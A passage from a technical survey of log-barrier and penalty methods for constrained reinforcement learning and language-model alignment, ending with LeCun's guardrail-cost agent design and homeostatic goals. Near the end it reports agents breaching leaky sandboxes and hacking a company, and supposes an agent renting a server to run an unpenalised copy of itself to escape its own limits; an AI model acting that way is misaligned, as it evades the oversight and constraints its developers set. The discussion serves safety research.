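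Other work suggests that safe learning does not require the number of samples to grow with the sixth power of 1/ε. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) lists methods that learn a model of the environment and stay safe with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². That number also grows with the square of the number of states, which rules out these methods for camera images but not for small grids.

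Their own method reaches 1/ε² by moving the dangerous part of learning into a simulator, where it trains good policies for a range of similar tasks, plus one policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, it starts with the safe policy and runs a promising candidate in a small, random share of episodes. It drops the candidate if the measured rewards or costs differ from the predictions, and otherwise gradually raises the share. They proved that no method can beat this rate, even one that may break the constraint while it learns. With a suitable simulator, staying safe therefore requires almost no extra real samples.

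On a 7 × 7 grid where the agent's moves had an unknown amount of randomness, all the tested methods, including LB-SGD, stayed safe. The new method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others. It requires the real task to resemble the simulated ones and a single policy to be safe in all of them. If the tasks vary too widely, the simulator helps little.

Safety here is again an average, this time over the random choice of policy. If the safe policy is 0.5 inside the limit and a candidate is 1 outside it, a mixture that runs the candidate in a third of episodes still counts as safe. The method starts far below that share because it allows for the worst possible candidate. With the same safe policy and a discount factor of 0.9, an untested candidate runs in at most about one episode in 41.

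## Soft actor-critic with a smoothed log barrier

LB-SGD avoids the steepest part of the barrier by shortening its steps near the boundary. Most reinforcement-learning programs don't control their steps that closely, and many start from a random policy that already breaks the limit. These programs need a usable cost at and beyond the boundary, which an infinite barrier doesn't provide. Computer arithmetic also limits how high the barrier can rise before the boundary.

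### How high a barrier a computer can represent

A computer stores each number with a fixed count of binary digits, so any format has a largest number below 1. That number is the closest the agent on the interval can get to the edge without reaching it, and the log barrier −ln(1 − x²) has its highest finite value there.

| Number format | Distance from the edge | Highest finite barrier cost | Slope there |
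|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 | 17 million |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 4.9 | 255 |

Developers often train large neural networks in bfloat16. In that format, 0.999 rounds to 1, so an agent that would settle 0.001 inside an edge at 1 ends up on the edge.

The subtraction causes this ceiling, not the logarithm. Floating-point formats represent numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near 1, so a program that stores the margin directly can reach a log barrier of about 87 even in bfloat16. But a learner with a cost limit has to calculate its margin as the limit minus an estimated cost. With a limit of 25, the smallest positive margin is 0.125, the spacing between bfloat16 numbers just below 25, so the barrier rises only to 2.1 before it becomes infinite.

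At the edge of the safe set, the log barrier and its slope are infinite, and past the edge the logarithm is undefined. A single sample at or past the edge can ruin the update for its whole batch, as it can when it enters a critic's target.

Programmers can avoid these values by clipping the cost at some maximum, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* that clipping removes the gradient. (This is not the group that trained the driving policy.) If a program clips −ln h at 10, the cost is flat for every margin h below 0.000045, including negative ones. An agent at x = 1.1 whose reward is x then gets no push back toward safety from the cost, and the reward moves it further out.

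### Continuing the barrier as a straight line

A better repair limits the slope and lets the cost keep rising. The weighted log barrier applies down to a small margin s, and a straight line takes over from there:

cost = −w ln h if h ≥ s, and −w ln s + (w/s)(s − h) if h < s.

The line matches the logarithm's value and slope at s, so the join is smooth enough for gradient descent. OmniSafe's cap on IPO's multiplier has the same effect.

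*Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) introduced this extension for image segmentation, in which a network decides which pixels belong to an object such as an organ. The paper sets s = w², so the line's slope is 1/w. Lowering the weight w therefore weakens the barrier well inside the safe set but strengthens it outside.

| Weight w | Line starts at margin | Cost at the boundary | Largest push |
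|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.35 | 20 |

Because the push has a maximum, a reward that rises steeply enough can carry the agent through the wall. At w = 0.1, an agent whose reward rises by 9.9 per unit toward a flat wall stops 0.0101 inside the wall. If the reward rises by 10.1 per unit, the agent crosses the wall and never stops, because the push stays at 10 however far out the agent goes. The quadratic relaxation used in predictive control would stop the agent some distance outside the wall.

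Kervadec and colleagues needed a cost that was defined everywhere because an untrained network breaks most of its constraints. They trained networks on facts about each object instead of full pixel labels. For example, an object's area had to be within 10 per cent of a known value and its centre within 20 pixels of a known point. Finding a network that satisfies such constraints is a hard training problem, so the usual search for a safe starting point was impractical. They began with a larger w and lowered it during training, as an interior-point solver does.

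In one test, the network had to pick out the darker of two noisy circles using only constraints on the target circle's size and position. Scores measured overlap with the correct region, from 0 to 1. The straight-line barrier scored 0.945, a modified Lagrangian method 0.798 and a standard Lagrange multiplier 0.005. On prostate scans with constraints derived from a box around the organ, the barrier scored 0.813, while two Lagrangian methods and a squared penalty all scored zero. Training on full pixel labels scored 0.880.

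Some constraints on the prostate scans require the network to mark more pixels, and others require it to mark fewer. A penalty has no slope once its constraint holds, so an update that repairs one constraint can break another. The barrier still has a slope then, so both constraints affect every update. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) uses the same function for the same reason.

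The guarantee for convex problems also holds with the smoothed barrier. The implied multiplier is w/h when the margin h is above s and w/s when it is below, so the multiplier times the margin is never more than w, and the log barrier's proof gives the same bound. But the solution may now lie outside the safe set, in which case a high reward doesn't make it acceptable.

### Soft actor-critic with cost critics

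Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that stores its past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. PPO, which IPO builds on, discards each batch after a few updates and usually needs more experience. Soft actor-critic also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which keeps it exploring.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined it with the straight-line barrier in a method called CSAC-LB, which they had first described in the 2024 preprint. A reward critic predicts the total discounted reward that will follow an action, and two cost critics predict the total discounted cost. The actor minimises the average, over states from the buffer, of

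α ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + P(max(C₁(s, a), C₂(s, a))).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and α sets the weight given to randomness. Q is the reward critic's prediction, C₁ and C₂ are the cost critics' predictions, and P is the barrier term.

IPO averages the cost and then applies the barrier, whereas CSAC-LB applies the barrier to each prediction and then averages. Suppose the limit is 15 and the predicted cost is 0 from half of the states and 20 from the other half. The average of 10 satisfies IPO's constraint, but CSAC-LB still penalises actions in the states with a predicted cost of 20. Because CSAC-LB applies its barrier to the critics' predictions of future cost from each state, the barrier is only as accurate as the critics.

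The 2025 version uses the larger of the two cost predictions because an actor that favors actions with low predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one critic, the lowest of the ten predictions is on average 1.5 below the true cost. With the larger of two independent predictions for each action, the lowest is on average only 0.7 below. Two critics that learn from the same buffer make similar errors, so the real improvement is probably smaller. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao et al., 2025) addresses the same bias by adding a cost for visits to regions already known to be risky.

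In the 2024 version, the barrier term acts only after the predicted cost passes the limit. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that even a small push inside the limit could make the policy needlessly cautious. They defined the margin as

h = 1 − max(0, predicted cost − limit),

so it stays at 1, where the logarithm is zero, as long as the prediction is within the limit. They used w = 0.5, which gives these values:

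| Predicted cost above the limit | Barrier term | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 2 |

This is a penalty, not a barrier, because it has no effect inside the safe set. It pushes a policy that starts outside the set back toward the limit with a constant slope of 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to a penalty that rises exponentially, but the formula is linear for any excess above 0.75. If each further unit of predicted cost brings more than two units of predicted reward, the actor does better by going further past the limit.

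The preprint also states that the best value of the new objective is never below the best allowed reward. This holds because the barrier term is zero for every policy whose predicted costs stay within the limit. This bound doesn't guarantee that the policy with the best value is safe.

### Tests in simulation and on the Unitree A1

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2024 version on two kinds of simulated task, with five random seeds each. The first is PointGoal, an obstacle-avoidance task. In the second, a four-legged Unitree A1 robot has to use as little energy as possible while keeping its speed within 20 per cent of a target, either 0.375 or 0.9 metres per second.

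The paper compares CSAC-LB with three other versions of soft actor-critic. One deducts 30 from the reward when the agent violates a constraint, and another adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The third, WCSAC, limits the average cost over the worse half of outcomes rather than over all outcomes.

| Method | PointGoal | A1 at 0.375 m/s | A1 at 0.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deduction | stayed at the start | learned to walk | sped up and fell |
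| Lagrange multiplier | learned, then got worse | stood still | stood still |
| WCSAC | stayed at the start | learned to walk | some runs broke down numerically |
| CSAC-LB | learned and kept its performance | learned to walk | learned to gallop |

The fixed deduction and WCSAC had fewer violations than CSAC-LB on PointGoal, but only because their robots didn't go anywhere. The multiplier method got worse because collisions were rare. Each safe batch lowered the multiplier, and in many runs it fell almost to zero, so the policy could ignore the obstacles. CSAC-LB's penalty doesn't depend on recent batches in this way, so a long safe period can't weaken it.

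The A1 tests provide less evidence about the barrier's effect on falls. A fall reduces the robot's reward by 800 and adds 10 to its cost, which the barrier turns into a penalty of at most 20. Nearly all the incentive to stay upright therefore comes from the reward, and the barrier mainly controls speed.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the policies on a real A1 without further training, and only the CSAC-LB policy could walk. The fixed deduction and WCSAC had also produced walking policies in simulation at the lower speed, but these failed on the robot. Zhang and colleagues credit CSAC-LB's success to its exploration near the limit, but they don't report the number of trials or falls. The CSAC-LB policy had learned to accelerate by jumping, but the real robot gained little speed this way because the simulator didn't model its rubber feet properly.

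The preprint doesn't separate the effects of the barrier's shape and a fixed penalty rate on violations. Soft actor-critic with a constant multiplier of 2 above the limit would have been a useful comparison, since the two penalties differ only for small violations. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues report that CSAC-LB significantly outperforms its baselines, with consistently high returns and strict adherence to the constraints.

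### A barrier that acts before the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the barrier's push while the cost is still within the limit. Its method, PCPO, applies the straight-line barrier to the policy's average cost, just as IPO applies the infinite one. The default weight is 0.05, so the largest push is 20.

Each PCPO update changes the policy by a fixed amount, measured by how much the action probabilities shift, and the slope of the objective sets only the direction. When the estimated cost is over the limit, the barrier's steep slope turns the update toward lower cost without making it larger. This avoids the overly long steps that a steep barrier causes in ordinary gradient descent.

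Yang and colleagues contrast this early push with Lagrangian methods, which they say impose no penalty until the policy breaks the limit. That is true of a one-sided penalty, but a Lagrange multiplier keeps pushing inside the limit as long as it is above zero. The barrier differs, as in IPO, because its push responds immediately to the margin.

PCPO also adds an exploration reward near the limit, so that the agent learns more about the actions that matter most for the constraint. The reward for an action is the product of two factors. One is close to 1 when the average cost is near the limit and falls toward zero further away. The other increases with

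|cost advantage| / |margin|,

where the cost advantage is how much more the action costs than the policy's average in that state. Yang and colleagues say that this doesn't reward unsafe behaviour. But the formula uses absolute values, so an action that raises the future cost by 2 earns the same bonus as one that lowers it by 2. Yang and colleagues' 2025 preprint says that the bonus applies only when the policy is moving toward lower cost, a condition that the formula doesn't contain.

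PCPO was tested on four simulated robots with a speed limit, using six seeds each. Every time step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit for each robot was half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. EPO uses a penalty outside the limit. The table gives reward first and cost second.

| Robot (cost limit) | IPO | EPO | TRPO with multiplier | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,096 / 247 | 1,119 / 218 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
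| Walker (333) | 3,138 / 344 | 2,672 / 318 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant (465) | 3,966 / 505 | 2,975 / 442 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,835 / 476 | 2,680 / 429 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

PCPO and EPO met all four limits, and PCPO earned 20 to 40 per cent more reward than EPO. IPO earned the most reward on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit on both. It also exceeded the limit on most tasks in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison. In two other tasks, where a robot circles inside a boundary, PCPO earned the most reward and kept its cost at about 89, below the limit of 100.

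An agent can meet these limits and still speed often. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so Ant, with an average cost of 449, was over the speed limit at least 45 per cent of the time. The margin was also small, and in the preprint's tests with ten new random seeds, PCPO's average cost was slightly over the limit on Hopper, at 252.5, and on Ant, at 465.9.

Yang and colleagues also tried other barrier shapes. The inverse barrier did so poorly that they left out its results. An exponential cost and a quadratic one were less stable than the straight-line barrier, but the quadratic comparison is unfair because that cost was the squared distance from the limit on either side, which pushes a safe policy up to the limit. They also found that a smaller w increases both reward and cost, as the theory predicts.

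### Violations during training

CSAC-LB and PCPO both give up safety during training. Zhang and colleagues say they want a good policy for later use, rather than one that avoids every violation while it learns, and they argue that an agent without prior knowledge has to visit unsafe states to find the limit.

The cost critics can't learn without visits to unsafe states. The actor's push away from danger is the slope of the barrier multiplied by the slope of the predicted cost. If the buffer contains only safe steps, the critics learn to predict zero cost everywhere, so the predicted cost has no slope and the actor gets no push, however steep the barrier is. Learning is also slow when violations are rare. If one stored step in a thousand is a collision, 77 per cent of batches of 256 contain none.

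LB-SGD, by contrast, stays safe while it learns but needs far more measurements. A finite barrier is more practical for a robot trained in simulation, as the A1 was, because violations there waste only computing time. A robot learning on real hardware would actually fall and collide with things.

Neither method has a sound limit on how many violations occur during training. Yang and colleagues state that PCPO accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without limit as training continues. Their proof compares the minimum improvement each method guarantees per update. But a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't mean a larger actual improvement, and the objective combines reward with cost, so it can improve while violations get worse.

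## Language models trained with a log barrier

A language model's unsafe behaviour during training does little harm, because nobody acts on the answers it produces while learning. In *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the straight-line barrier to train chatbots that must meet set standards.

Developers usually turn a pre-trained language model into a chatbot in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce good answers to sample prompts. Alignment then raises its scores from reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to rate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When there are several qualities, developers take a weighted sum of the scores and choose the weights by trial and error. They also penalise the model for drifting from its fine-tuned version, so that it can still do the task.

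An L3M goes through both stages at once. It minimises the fine-tuning loss while its average score for each quality has to reach a threshold. The developer can require an average harmlessness of at least 3 instead of guessing a weight that produces it. The margin h is the average score minus the threshold, and the safe set contains the parameter values that meet every threshold. Training includes no penalty for drift, so the developer doesn't have to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

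### The training loop

With m constraints, the model minimises the loss plus the average of m barrier costs. Each constraint pushes with a strength of w/(m × max(h, s)), where s is the margin at which the straight line takes over from the logarithm. During training w falls exponentially from 1 to 0.000001, and s is always w². If s stayed fixed, the greatest push, w/s, would fade along with w, and the constraints would disappear just when they should become strict. For a single constraint:

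| Barrier weight w | Greatest push, s = w² | Greatest push, s fixed at 0.01 | Push at a margin of 0.1, s = w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Other choices of s also work if s shrinks faster than w, but not so fast that w ln s stays large. If s shrinks in proportion to w, the greatest push stays constant, and the barrier becomes a fixed penalty outside the limit and no penalty inside it. A rival method uses this design.

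Each training step works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to improve the task or the constraints.
2. For the task, follow the slope of the loss on a batch of sample answers.
3. For the constraints, let the model answer a batch of prompts, score the answers, and update a moving average of each margin.
4. Make answers that scored above the threshold more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the push at the averaged margin.
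5. Shorten the slope to a length of at most 1 if it is longer, and update the parameters.

The coin toss lets the program shorten the two slopes separately, since their sizes can differ a lot.

An interior-point solver finds the settling point before it lowers the weight w, whereas an L3M takes only one step at each weight. With 340,000 training examples in batches of 64, one pass through the data takes about 5,300 steps, so w falls by roughly a quarter of a per cent per step. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for a problem like theirs.

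The margin has to be estimated from small batches. Because it only sets the size of the push, the estimate can include earlier batches through a moving average, which has a smoothing factor of 0.1. Suppose the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 2. The average of a batch is then typically off by 0.25, and the moving average by about 0.06 if each new batch counts for a tenth. That is still a large error late in training. At w = 0.001, a true margin of 0.03 could easily be estimated as −0.03, which would raise the push from 0.03 to 1,000. Step 5 limits the effect of such errors. The barrier then works roughly like a switch, with a full-sized correction when the estimate is below the threshold and almost none when it is above.

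### Lengths, scores and perplexity

Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. They report the average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower is better, and call it "perplexity", a name that usually refers to the exponential of this number. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it from 1.316 to 0.805.

Their first constraints set a lower and an upper limit on the average answer length, in tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 121.6.

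| Allowed average length | Middle of the range | Average length reached | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 75 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 100–150 | 125 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50–75 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 112.5 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 137.5 | 126.5 | 0.809 |
| 75–87.5 | 81.25 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 112.5–125 | 118.75 | 117.3 | 0.810 |

Every model met its limits with almost no loss in task performance. Most ended within two tokens of the middle of the allowed range, whereas a model that followed the central path down to w = 0.000001 would have ended just inside the limit nearest to its preferred length. The barrier probably centred the models early in training, when w was close to 1, and the task then had too little effect on length to move them back.

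The second set of constraints used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, trained on 161,000 human comparisons. When one score rises, the other tends to fall. Dhillon and colleagues compared the barrier with a Lagrange multiplier learned during training.

| Helpfulness threshold | Harmlessness threshold | Perplexity, learned multiplier | Perplexity, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
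| 4 | 0 | – | 0.804 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 0.809 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 4 | – | 0.817 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 0.816 |

Both methods met the thresholds, and the barrier models had lower perplexity in all three comparisons. The differences were only 0.004 to 0.008, while the standard deviation between test examples was 0.3. The multiplier models also gave up task performance by scoring further above the thresholds than required. Dhillon and colleagues found the multiplier extremely sensitive to its learning rate, so a better rate might have eliminated the difference. The barrier's clear advantage is that it doesn't require a search for that rate.

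### The barrier's price and a learned price

Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), applies the same barrier to training on human preferences. The model is trained to win comparisons on one quality as often as possible while keeping its win rate on every other quality above a threshold. As in IPO, the slope of the barrier acts as a Lagrange multiplier, which here equals w/max(h, w²).

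The thesis, like the L3M paper, points out that this Lagrange multiplier satisfies complementary slackness by design, meaning that each constraint either holds with nothing to spare or has a multiplier of zero. For the barrier, the multiplier times the margin is never more than w inside the limit, so the product approaches zero as w does. But satisfying this rule doesn't make the multiplier correct. Both works give the multiplier of a constraint at its limit as 1/w, divided by the number of constraints in the L3M version. This value grows without bound as w falls, whereas the true multiplier is usually finite. The multiplier is correct only if the model has reached the settling point, where the margin equals w divided by the true multiplier, and taking one training step at each value of w doesn't ensure this.

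In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared the barrier with a learned multiplier within one method, MOPO, and called the multiplier version "empirically superior". With three qualities, the multiplier version scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness, while the barrier version scored 0.30, 0.19 and 0.18. With two qualities, the multiplier version was usually slightly ahead on assistant tasks, but the barrier version did better on both scores in several summarisation tasks. With the OpenChat model, for instance, the barrier version scored 0.63 for avoiding invented content and 0.50 for faithfulness, against 0.61 and 0.49 for the multiplier version. Most of these gaps are about as large as the variation between runs.

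MOPO also periodically resets each threshold to a fixed fraction of the level the model has recently reached. If that fraction were 0.9, the level could fall to 35 per cent of its starting value after ten resets, so a developer who needs a firm minimum would have to keep the threshold constant.

MOPO also trains language models with a log barrier, and came later than L3Ms. Its barrier is finite everywhere, like the one in L3Ms. A barrier that rose to infinity would be undefined whenever the estimated margin fell below zero, as happens in IPO.

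### A fixed penalty

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known method that uses a learned multiplier. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximises the average reward while the average cost has to stay below a limit d. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that adjusting the multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the training run. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

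average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d),

with a fixed λ. They base it on exact-penalty theory, according to which a finite slope can hold an optimiser at the limit if it is steep enough.

The argument is short for a convex problem. Let x* be the best allowed point, f the reward and λ* the true multiplier. Then f(x) + λ*h(x) ≤ f(x*) for every x. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the penalised reward satisfies

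f(x) − λ|h(x)| ≤ f(x*) − (λ − λ*)|h(x)|.

If λ is larger than λ*, the right-hand side is below f(x*), so no point outside the safe set can be optimal. In the interval example with reward x, where λ* = 0.5, a penalty of 0.6 per unit of negative margin stops the agent at exactly x = 1.

The result therefore holds only if the problem is convex, the true multiplier λ* is finite, λ is above λ*, and the optimiser finds the best point. A strictly safe point guarantees that λ* is finite and limits its size. If some policy has a margin of 0.25 and earns 5 less than the best allowed policy, λ* is at most 5/0.25 = 20. As with IPO, the problem is convex over all mixtures of policies but not over a network's parameters.

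Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't need convexity. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under the penalty gets at least as much reward as the best allowed policy, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The reward claim holds because the best allowed policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must score at least as high. If that policy exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be more than R and its total score negative, but the best allowed policy scores at least zero. This last step assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can go down to −R, λ has to be twice as large.

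The theorem guarantees little about the trained model, because Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20 and clipped scores at 50, which gives ε = 2.5, while their cost only ranges from 0 to 1. They report choosing λ by experiment, without using R. With λ between 3 and 10, about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, were still unsafe. At λ = 30, every answer was safe by the cost model's score, but many were much less helpful.

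In theory a larger λ shouldn't reduce helpfulness, because the penalty is zero within the limit. One possible explanation for the reduction is noise in the batch averages. Suppose each answer has a cost of 0 or 1, the true average is 0.45 and the limit is 0.5. In a batch of 16 answers, the average exceeds the limit 26 per cent of the time, and training then applies the full penalty to a policy that is already safe.

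Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, which may matter more than the penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons, so training on two harmless answers raises the cost of the slightly worse one. On 1,000 test answers, it marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The new cost model learns only from "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and on the same test it misclassified 22 of the safe answers and 8 of the 534 unsafe ones.

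To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained all four combinations and tested them on the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. WildGuard is an independent safety classifier.

| Cost model | Constraint method | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
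| CS-RLHF | learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty helped with both cost models, and more with the better one. The size of the gain is less certain for new kinds of attack, because Pandit and colleagues modelled some of their own prompts on JailbreakBench. They didn't test a barrier, which would have the advantage that the developer doesn't need to know λ*, because the maximum push of an L3M's barrier eventually exceeds any finite multiplier.

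### From averages to single answers

All of these methods constrain an average, so, like IPO, they don't limit the worst case. Suppose an L3M has to reach an average harmlessness of 4. It scores 4.2 on 99 ordinary prompts, then complies with one dangerous request and scores −10. Its average is 4.06, so it still meets the threshold.

The average does limit how often such answers occur if scores have a maximum. With a maximum of 5 and an average of 4, at most one answer in 15 can score −10 or lower. But this limit holds only for the mix of prompts used in training. A user who sends only dangerous requests could get a harmful answer every time.

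Dhillon and colleagues describe two stricter kinds of constraint. The first requires every answer to reach the threshold, which they consider difficult to achieve in practice. The second requires a given share of answers to reach it. A developer can treat this share as an average by scoring each answer 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Rare failures are then hard to measure because most batches contain none.

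A developer can also check answers after training. Pandit and colleagues have the model write ten answers to each prompt, then pick the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If at least one of the ten is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε, as measured by the cost model. Choosing between finished answers doesn't require a gradient, so the penalty could jump to infinity at the limit, which would rule out every answer over it. On 80 prompts, human judges found 76 of the chosen answers safe with CS-RLHF and 49 with Safe RLHF. The method can't help if all ten answers are unsafe or the cost model scores them wrongly.

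*BarrierSteer* (2026) intervenes while the model is still writing. It applies a zeroing condition to the model's internal states, the numbers a network computes to produce its next word. The condition therefore acts on each answer separately, including answers to prompts unlike those in training. An engineer can measure a robot's distance to a wall, but a margin on internal states protects users only if it reliably separates the states that lead to harmful text from those that don't.

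## Hard-wired safety costs proposed for advanced AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and chairs the company AMI Labs, wants future AI agents to compute fixed safety costs every time they choose an action. These costs would apply for as long as the agent runs, unlike a barrier used only in training.

### Guardrail costs in a planning agent

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes an agent that plans with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the world would change under an imagined sequence of actions. A task cost T measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs G, which are immutable, apply to every predicted state along the way. The agent looks for the actions that minimise

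T(s_N) + Σ G(s_t),

where s_t is the predicted state at step t and N is the length of the plan. As LeCun notes, this is model predictive control. His version would plan at several levels of detail, for example from "go to Paris" down to standing up from a chair, with guardrails at each level.

LeCun doesn't prescribe a shape for G, so it need not rise to infinity. If it stays finite, an urgent task can outweigh it. Suppose a household robot has three routes past a person, and the guardrail cost of each route is measured only when the robot is closest to the person. One guardrail has a cost of 10 if the robot touches the person and zero otherwise. The two barriers have a weight of 1 and use the clearance in metres as the margin.

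| Route | Clearance | Task cost | Total, fixed charge | Total, log barrier | Total, inverse barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 5 | 15 | infinite | infinite |
| Close | 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 14.3 | 22 |
| Wide | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |

The robot takes the close route under the fixed charge and the log barrier, and the wide route under the inverse barrier. If the task becomes ten times as urgent, the task costs rise to 50, 120 and 160. The robot then walks into the person under the fixed charge, at a total cost of 60, and takes the close route under either barrier. A barrier would therefore rule out contact at any level of urgency, but urgency would still affect how close the robot comes.

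Whether a barrier cost rules out unsafe plans also depends on the search method. LeCun's slides list both tree searches and gradient methods. A tree search can discard any plan with infinite cost, but a gradient method would need a relaxed barrier, which a steep enough task cost can overcome.

Another module, the configurator, adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the design, points out that the configurator modulates the costs and is therefore the only way for people to change the agent's motivations. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to adjust the guardrails. Fixing a guardrail's formula doesn't help much if its relative weight can change, because even with a barrier, the weight determines how close to the edge the agent settles.

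LeCun remains confident that engineers can make such systems safe. When Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents with rogue agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, he replied that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he conceded that it is hard to fully constrain a language model through fine-tuning alone, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects objective-driven systems to do better because they would check safety constraints before acting. He said that building them won't be simple but is an engineering problem. He compared the task to making aircraft safe in another talk, summarised in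 Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that AMI Labs is still developing the world models that the design depends on. A guardrail against leaving a sandbox would work only if the agent could tell that it was about to leave.

### Goals with a set point

Some alignment researchers would rather change the task goals, so that an agent has less reason to approach a wall in the first place. They take their model from the body, which keeps its temperature and water content within a healthy range. An agent with homeostatic goals tries to keep several quantities near their targets instead of maximising any of them. A simple reward for this is

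reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)².

Squaring the distance from a target penalizes too much as heavily as too little, and it penalizes one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Ten quantities that each miss by 1 give a total cost of 10, while one that misses by 10 gives a cost of 100, so the agent first attends to the quantity furthest from its target. For goals with no natural upper limit, such as savings, supporters suggest diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, where each doubling adds the same amount.

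Like a recentred barrier, the squared cost has its minimum at a chosen point, but it is finite everywhere. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips and another part of the agent's reward pays a fixed amount for each extra clip. The squared cost below has a weight of 0.01. The log barrier has a weight of 1 and edges at 90 and 110 clips, which together give it the same curvature at the target.

| Reward per extra clip | Squared cost settles at | Log barrier settles at |
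|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 104.1 |
| 1 | 150 | 109.0 |
| 10 | 600 | 109.9 |

The barrier resists a competing reward much better than the squared cost does, but it can make the agent overprotective. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a thief will take all 100 clips. Under the squared cost, an empty bin costs 100, so the expected cost of theft is 0.1 and the agent won't accept a higher cost than that for a lock. Under the barrier, an empty bin is outside the safe set, so the expected cost is infinite. If a fortress could remove the risk completely, the agent would accept any finite cost to build it.

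Homeostatic agents may also find ways around their own moderation. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 clips and has a small penalty on effort to prevent excess. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the penalty. Supporters of homeostatic goals reply that an agent with many goals would count the copy's side effects against its own targets, but this helps only with side effects the agent measures. Supporters have also built benchmarks for these goals, and so far neither standard language models nor standard reinforcement learners balance them reliably.

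### Limits on repeated acts

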